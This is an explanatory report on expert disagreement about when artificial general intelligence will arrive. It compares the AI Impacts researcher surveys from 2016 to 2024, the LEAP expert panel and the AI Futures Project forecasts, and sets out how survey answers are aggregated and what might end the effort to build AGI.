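# Expert disagreement on when AGI will arrive, and how long the ambition to build it can last

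## What is being forecast, and how a research ambition can end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Computer scientists have wanted to build something like it since the 1950s, and several of the world's largest technology companies now say they are trying. Well-informed people differ by decades on when these companies will succeed, and some doubt that they will.

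Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely estimates of AGI's arrival differ. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for the scenario "AI 2027", put the chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That spring, a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP had answered a similar question: if AGI arrives this century, when will it arrive? The median expert chose 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

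The two groups define their targets differently, which makes their disagreement larger rather than explaining it. The LEAP experts had the easier target, a system that beats nine in ten professionals at desk work, and they still gave the later date. Timing may explain some of the gap. The biggest single influence on the November forecast was a report on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which the evaluation group METR published after the LEAP survey had closed.

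If the short forecast is right, governments have about a year to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, concedes that events may then overtake much of the preparation it describes. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause or slow their most advanced work now. A date near 2050 would leave time to retrain workers and learn how to control such systems, but people would have to keep trying to build AGI, and keep funding the work, for another quarter of a century.

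### What counts as arrival

Two of the most-used milestones come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, working without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both include physical work. For HLMI, AI Impacts also told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore roles in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

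Both terms are easy to misread. As worded, FAOL requires only that the machines be possible to build, though Sarma and colleagues describe it as also requiring economic deployment. HLMI has an older meaning too. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in a survey to mean machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than every task.

AGI has no agreed definition. For the LEAP panel, it meant a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a definition with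 four conditions, one of which concerns robotics.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company sells a system with no robot body, and a customer tries it on five tasks:

- drafting a merger contract
- keeping a firm's accounts for a year
- planning a clinical trial
- replacing a leaking pipe under a sink
- lifting a frail patient out of bed

The system does the first three tasks better than nine in ten professionals, though not as well as the very best, and using it costs three times what a person would charge. It cannot do the other two. The contract, the accounts and the trial represent desk work in general.

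| Milestone | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as LEAP defined it | Yes | It beats most professionals at desk work and stays under the price limit |
| AGI as the AI Futures Project defines it | No | The best lawyers, accountants and trial designers still do better |
| AGI as Metaculus defines it | No | It has no robotic ability |
| HLMI | No | It cannot fix the pipe or lift the patient, and even its contracts cost more than a lawyer's |
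| FAOL | No | Nothing about it shows that anyone could build a machine plumber or nurse |

Conversely, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could satisfy the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition does not test whether a system can work independently for long stretches or come up with new scientific ideas.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations, to arrive decades apart. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

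The gap between the first capable system and its effects also causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it widely, and finally it changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The forecasts in the following chapters mostly concern the first stage.

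### Curves, medians and conditions

A careful forecaster spreads belief over many years. People in the field call the result a timeline. It is a curve that gives, for each year *t*, the probability *F(t)* that the milestone has arrived by then, so it can never fall. A forecaster's median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, which means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The median is not a prediction that the milestone will arrive in that year.

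Surveys usually capture only a few points on each person's curve. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which that average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that another analyst could make different choices in both the fitting and the averaging. The choice of a gamma distribution matters a good deal here because its curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent's view that HLMI may never come and turns such doubts into very late dates.

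A median also leaves out most of a forecast's probability distribution. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Their views are closer than those dates suggest. Erdil sees roughly a 20% chance that AI will rapidly surpass every human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo sees more than 50%, and both think the situation needs a serious plan.

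"If it happens, when?" and "will it happen by then?" are different questions, and confusing them makes forecasts look more confident than they are. The LEAP survey asked for both parts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, and so do the 25% chance by 2039 and the 75% chance by 2065. To remove the condition, one multiplies:

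*P*(AGI by year *t*) = *P*(AGI before 2100) × *P*(AGI by year *t*, given that it comes before 2100)

| By year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, the chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057. The figures are rough because they come from multiplying the median answers to separate questions, and perhaps no single expert holds exactly that combination of views. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute drops the condition in its headline, which gives only the median forecast of 2050. Many readers will wrongly take that to mean the experts saw an even chance of AGI by 2050.

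### The assumption that the work goes on

Most forecasts carry another condition that headlines seldom mention. AI Impacts told people answering the HLMI question to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This instruction is sensible if the aim is to learn how hard researchers think the problem is, but it means their answers leave out some of the ways the work could stop.

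It is hard to tell which events count as a major disruption of science. A world war clearly would count, but a slump in AI investment or a ban on the largest models would not stop research in fields like chemistry and astronomy. Some respondents may have allowed for such events while others ignored them.

Other forecasters make the same assumption in different words. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The RAND study mostly assumes that investment and scaling will continue. Scaling means improving AI by putting more computing power, data and money into broadly the same methods. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that another AI winter, a period when funding and interest fall sharply, remains plausible, but they do not analyze that case. The LEAP figure of 80% is an exception. The institute simply asked whether AGI would come before 2100, so the answer should in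 principle allow for wars, slumps and bans, though some panelists may not have thought of them.

The assumption that people will keep trying to build AGI matters far more to a long forecast than to a short one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the effort has a 2% chance of ending for good in any given year. The chance that it is still running is 98% after one year and about 62% (0.98^24) after 24 years, in 2050. The assumption therefore makes almost no difference to a forecast of AGI in 2027, but someone who gives AGI an even chance in 2050, assuming the work continues, would have to lower that chance to about 31%. Nobody knows the true rate. It may change over time, and an effort that stops may later resume, so some stops would only delay AGI. The history of earlier ambitions is one of the few places to look for evidence about the rate.

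### Five ways for an ambition to end

A research ambition here means a stated goal that people work towards over years, whether or not it is funded or feasible. It can end because it succeeds or because the goal proves impossible, as perpetual motion did once physicists understood energy. AGI seems unlikely to prove impossible in principle, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. But a goal that is possible in principle may still be beyond every method people have, and researchers can struggle for a long time to tell such a goal from an impossible one.

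The other three endings have little to do with whether the goal is possible. The money can run out. Researchers can drift to another goal, often a narrower one that pays sooner, even while their salaries continue. Or those with the power to stop the work can do so by law, by treaty or by agreement among the companies. These endings may also be temporary. A lapse, a period when almost nobody works on a goal that people once pursued, can last a few years or several generations, and people living through one can't tell how long it will last.

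The philosopher David Chalmers's term "defeater" is useful here. It comes from *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, and so on. The argument begins with a premise about AI of at least human level: "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything at all that prevents the outcome, the argument would be true by definition.

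Success is therefore not a defeater, and neither is impossibility, since people who cannot build something have no capacity for a defeater to thwart. Chalmers reasoned that someone who is able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, so defeaters are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, and his examples are shortages of resources and disasters such as a global war. Motivational defeaters are either a lack of will to build the thing or an opposing will that blocks it. He lists disinclination, since most people may not want such a machine as it gets closer, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

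Two of the endings fit this scheme easily. Researchers who leave for another goal have lost their inclination, and a ban is active prevention, even though it feels like a circumstance to an engineer who still wants to build. Money is harder to place. Chalmers counts financial resources, like energy, among the circumstances, and expects foreseeable supplies to go a long way. That classification fits a credit crisis, in which investors would pay if they could, better than a case in which investors have the money but no longer believe in the project. In the second case the cause is a loss of motivation, though the laboratory experiences it as a shortage of money. The distinction matters because money lost to a crisis may return when the crisis passes, while investors who have stopped believing would probably need a new result to change their minds.

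Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He also doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the matter at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent such machines, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

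## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the last, and most of the change came between two surveys held little more than a year apart.

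Polls of AI researchers predate this series. Donald Michie ran one in Britain in the 1970s. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of experts, whose median estimates for a 50% chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050, though their definition required only a machine that could do most human professions. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Zhang's respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, very close to what AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022.

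### The four rounds

The organisers of the first round invited everyone who had presented a paper in 2015 at the International Conference on Machine Learning or Neural Information Processing Systems, now called NeurIPS. According to MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance*, 1,634 people received the survey and 352 (about 22%) responded. AI Impacts recruited from the same two conferences in 2022. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

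The latest round invited people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but released them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

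| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Published accounts differ on two of these figures. For HLMI in the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2060 and Portfolio gives 2059. The forecast was 37 years from a survey held between June and August 2022, which lands in the middle of 2059, so the difference is probably rounding. The larger difference is over FAOL in the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, gives a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, for a 50% chance of FAOL. The 2136 date for the same round is 20 years later because it comes from combining everyone's answers into one curve.

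The forecast wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37, then 24, then 18 in later surveys. The forecast date barely moved during the first six years, then became 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that chance differences in sampling were very unlikely to explain this shift among respondents who had answered in the same format (*p* = 0.0001 for HLMI and about 0.005 for FAOL). The addition of four venues doesn't explain it either, since researchers from those venues held similar views to those from the original two. But each survey draws on a new year's authors, so the series mixes people who changed their minds with people who had just entered the field.

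Forecasts of narrower achievements moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, and it repeated 32 of these questions in 2022 and 2023. On average the expected date came forward by one year, but for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Of 18 tasks repeated from 2016, later respondents expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents did. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move than a date 37 years away. Even so, the HLMI dates look more like general impressions of the field, which a dramatic year can change a great deal. It is hard to believe that respondents reached them by adding up their expectations for individual tasks.

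In the 2023 round, the combined forecast also gave HLMI a small but important 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two decades before the forecast's median date.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers before averaging, and the fit is often imperfect. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through a third. The fit minimises the sum of squared errors in probability, so an error near 99% counts no more than an error of the same size near 50%. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the respondent's doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000.

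Such distortions have little effect on the combined forecast, which hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. His curves also rise to 100%, so the check does not cover people who think HLMI may never arrive.

The rule for combining the curves has a larger effect. Consider three invented researchers and the chance each gives to HLMI by three dates:

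| | By 2045 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Researcher C | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Mean of the three | 42% | 57% | 70% |
| Median of the three | 30% | 60% | 90% |

For 2045, the mean is 42% because A's confidence pulls it up, while the median is B's 30%. By 2100, C's doubts pull the mean down to 70%, while the median is 90%. If one draws straight lines between the dates, the mean and the median both reach 50% in the late 2050s, so reporting only that year hides the difference between them. The median reaches 80% around 2088, but the mean is still below 80% in 2100.

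Adamczewski also found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it in the real answers on HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations in the survey. For FAOL, the combined curve under AI Impacts' method reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority of respondents give full automation almost no chance for a very long time, and their answers keep the mean low.

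Averaging the years instead would be worse, because some respondents entered very large numbers. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

Forecasting specialists often recommend another rule, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, hardly different from the mean of 1% and 10%. The geometric rule gives about 1% for the first pair and 3% for the second. It fails on these data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the combined result to the same extreme. Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. He reported very low confidence that this was an improvement on the mean.

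Averaging also hides the effect of the two answer formats. In 2023, people asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a combined forecast of 17 years, or about 2040. People asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave one of 34 years, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and they report a blend of the two formats. Because every round uses the same blend, the trend between rounds is easier to trust than any single date.

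### How far the researchers disagree

The narrow shaded band around the average curve in the published graphs shows only the uncertainty in that average, which is small because the sample is large. A casual reader could easily mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

The raw answers from 2023 show the disagreement more clearly. In this table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

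| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Someone at the low end of the first row expected an even chance of HLMI around 2030, while someone at the high end did not expect one until the 2070s. Both answered the same question in the same format in the same month, so framing cannot explain the difference.

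Adamczewski found that respondents' forecasts of the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, with comparatively few in between. An average of about 50% would therefore describe a view that few respondents hold. HLMI forecasts also vary widely, but they do not split into two clusters.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. The headline date therefore depends partly on who replies.

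### Tasks against occupations

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL has narrowed since 2022, but it was still 56 years in the latest round. Researchers gave FAOL the later date in all four rounds, although it should, if anything, come first, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023, so the gap between the answers doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. It assigned the questions at random, so the gap is also unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

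Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap. One is that respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only before the HLMI question, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars and bans. This could explain only a small part of the gap. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, so if disruption alone were responsible, respondents would have to believe that an event capable of stopping automation was more than 90% likely in that time.

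The questions also come in a different order. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. "Every task" is more abstract, and a respondent may answer it without thinking of jobs such as midwife or roofer. This seems the most promising explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by dropping the preliminary questions for half the sample.

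Researchers may also see a job as more than a bundle of tasks. They may think a surgeon's work includes judgement and responsibility that no list of tasks would capture. When they imagine a whole profession, they may find it hard to ignore, as instructed, the advantages of simply being human.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a rough median estimate of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and 17% thought it had been faster in the first. But it also covers only areas in which AI researchers work, so it doesn't measure progress on jobs that few of them study.

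Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and pools the answers with equal weight. The pooled answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073, since his other changes barely affect the median years for HLMI and FAOL. Even after pooling, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

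The combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two groups that gave very different answers, and weighting them equally is a convention. If the preliminary questions do make the FAOL date artificially late, a fair combined date would be earlier. Still, pooling corrects a bias in how others use the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Most readers have therefore seen the earlier date without learning that the same survey produced another one 69 years later.

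Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the wording of a different question in the series, on human extinction. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about such outcomes in four ways and received similar answers each time. It cannot defend its timelines in the same way, because they change by decades with the wording.

### Who replies, and who is missing

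The response rate fell from about 22% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. With so few replies, the views of nonrespondents could change the result considerably. For example, if respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 50% on average, and everyone else on the list would have put it at 40%, the average for the whole list would be 41%.

Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 survey, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could not make the same comparison for opinions on AGI, because people who ignored the invitation never gave theirs. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the published dates too early.

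The early forecasts are not just the wishes of people who want the technology soon. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 34% of respondents said slower progress would make them most hopeful about the future, and the same share said faster progress would.

The shortage of staff from the leading AI companies probably pushes the result the other way. These researchers see new models months before anyone else and know which experiments have failed. AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in the 2024 round. It finds its sample through published papers, and those companies now publish less at the six venues.

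There is some evidence that company researchers and academics hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to correct a survey of 1,580 people, and an employee with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe in rapid progress. But if the same difference extends to arrival dates, a sample that included company researchers in proportion to their numbers would have a median arrival date earlier than 2042.

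The AI Impacts respondents were also cautious about explosive growth. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. They gave only a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist two years after HLMI. The 2016 answers were the same, except that respondents then gave a 50% chance of such machines within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 60% in 2023. Researchers' views of what would follow HLMI changed little over those seven years, even though its expected arrival date moved 14 years earlier.

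### A forecast that events overtook

One task in the December 2024 survey was solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the respondents' median forecast for when AI would do this was about 2054. In September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the forecast, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

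This miss is hard to excuse, even though a median of 2054 does not rule out 2026 and anyone who makes dozens of forecasts should expect a few bad misses. The respondents gave the achievement an even chance of happening within about 30 years, and it took 21 months. Mathematics is also close to their own expertise, unlike surgery or retail sales. In 2023, shortly before progress became much faster, researchers gave later dates for most tasks than their colleagues had in 2016.

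Many others made similar forecasts. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected finding something new to be much harder for AI than answering hard questions with known solutions. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he set many of his early forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Survey respondents may have reasoned similarly, though nobody asked them to explain their answers.

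The 28-year error about theorems does not imply an equally large error in the HLMI date. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and the work requires no body. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they learn to do, which may well be physical. The error casts more doubt on forecasts of AGI defined by intellectual work alone, because mathematical research was expected to be among the last kinds of intellectual work that AI could do.

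The 2042 median is also two years old. AI Impacts collected the responses before AI had solved any of these problems, and each round has produced an earlier HLMI date than the one before. If AI Impacts asked the same questions now, researchers would probably give an earlier date.

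## The LEAP panel: how experts, forecasters and the public differ

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month, often about outcomes that can be checked within a few years. Each AI Impacts survey, by contrast, goes to a new group of researchers, most of whom never learn how accurate their forecasts were. On most of the measures checked so far, the LEAP panel underestimated progress.

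### Who answers, and how

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, chosen as the sort of people policymakers would consult. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The researchers put the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and to 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Their record is therefore not in AI, and nobody has tested them on forecasts that run for decades.

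For most numerical questions, panelists give a middle estimate along with a low and a high one. The median expert, for example, expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The institute compares the groups' medians and also pools everyone's answers into a single distribution. The spread of a pooled distribution has two sources:

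total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

In the first three surveys, the two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. Even if all the experts agreed on their central estimates, about half of the spread would remain, because each expert is also unsure of their own answer.

The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Differences between the four groups of experts were small. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. LEAP gives little support to the common idea that economists are more sceptical of AI than computer scientists. It is a weaker test of whether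 company insiders are more optimistic, because only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### The date of 2050

In the survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

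Because of that condition, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% only when their conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), in about 2057 or 2058. An expert who gives AGI a 40% chance this century does not reach an overall 50% before 2100, however early their conditional date is.

The superforecasters now think AGI by mid-century is much more likely than they did in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in a tournament the institute ran that year, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. Their LEAP medians imply about 40% by 2047. The two questions are worded differently, but that probably does not explain the doubling.

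In the first LEAP surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. By spring 2026, they expected more progress than experts on some questions. They thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters may be quicker to respond to new evidence, which is part of what makes them good at forecasting, but they may also have had more to correct because their earlier estimate was lower.

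### What might stop it

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey leaves out their answers. Panelists' reasons for earlier forecasts give a partial picture. In the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers August and September 2025, many of those who expected AI to use relatively little electricity doubted that AI spending could last. One wrote that the economics were "obviously not sustainable", with companies putting billions into data centres while their AI businesses lost huge sums. Others pointed to difficulty getting permits, water and transmission lines. Those who expected more electricity use thought that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, would sustain the spending.

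By the end of 2025 the panel was divided over whether high valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Panellists also mentioned regulation, but mainly as something that would slow the approval of AI-designed drugs, which would limit the use of AI rather than its development.

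So at least some panelists considered a collapse in funding, but it is impossible to tell how far they lowered their AGI forecasts because of it. The 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100 that AGI exists includes every way the work could fail or stop, as well as the possibility that the machines exist but the panelists still disagree about the definition.

### Forecasting a vote

That last possibility arises because the institute sometimes asks LEAP panelists to predict what other panelists will say. A question in the first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert's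 answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

Critics objected that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both could reasonably answer 23%, although the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

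The institute has kept the method, which is defensible because no measurement can settle which of three scenarios best describes the world, and a later vote at least gives it something to score forecasts against. The AGI question is also better designed. It asks for the chance that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, so the 80% is a real probability, but that agreement might come years after AGI is built. The institute has announced monthly surveys only until 2028, so respondents have to imagine a vote by a panel that may no longer exist.

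Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included robots that load dishwashers in some homes and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and panelists had no slower option. One of the LEAP paper's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" would also cover slower worlds. In mathematics, however, the scenario was too slow, because it had AI still rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, and that stopped being true in the autumn of 2026.

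### The forecasts against events

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines those results with the institute's figures. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of hard programming problems. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

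| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

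The programming forecast proved too low almost at once. Panelists made it between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the institute reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected in five years' time. But a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so AI as a whole had improved less than the jump from one problem to five suggests.

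The panel did better than the AI Impacts respondents on the Millennium Prize Problems, but its forecasts were still much too late. In the summer of 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 puts a 50% chance around 2037, about 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts median of 2054 and 11 years after it actually happened. Some of the error may come from how people read the question. Many panelists with low forecasts noted that the prize rules require at least two years of checking after publication, which would rule out an early date however good the mathematics was. Many with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics tended to ignore such statements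 or dismiss them as corporate talk. The optimists were right to take the claim seriously, although a different company reached the milestone first.

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most but still too low. He blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds a couple of points a year will end up far too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too optimistic.

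These misses are not independent, because most of them stem from the same faster progress in reasoning and coding. A review by one panelist can cover only some of the panel's many questions. Most forecasters were also right about something important in expecting no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

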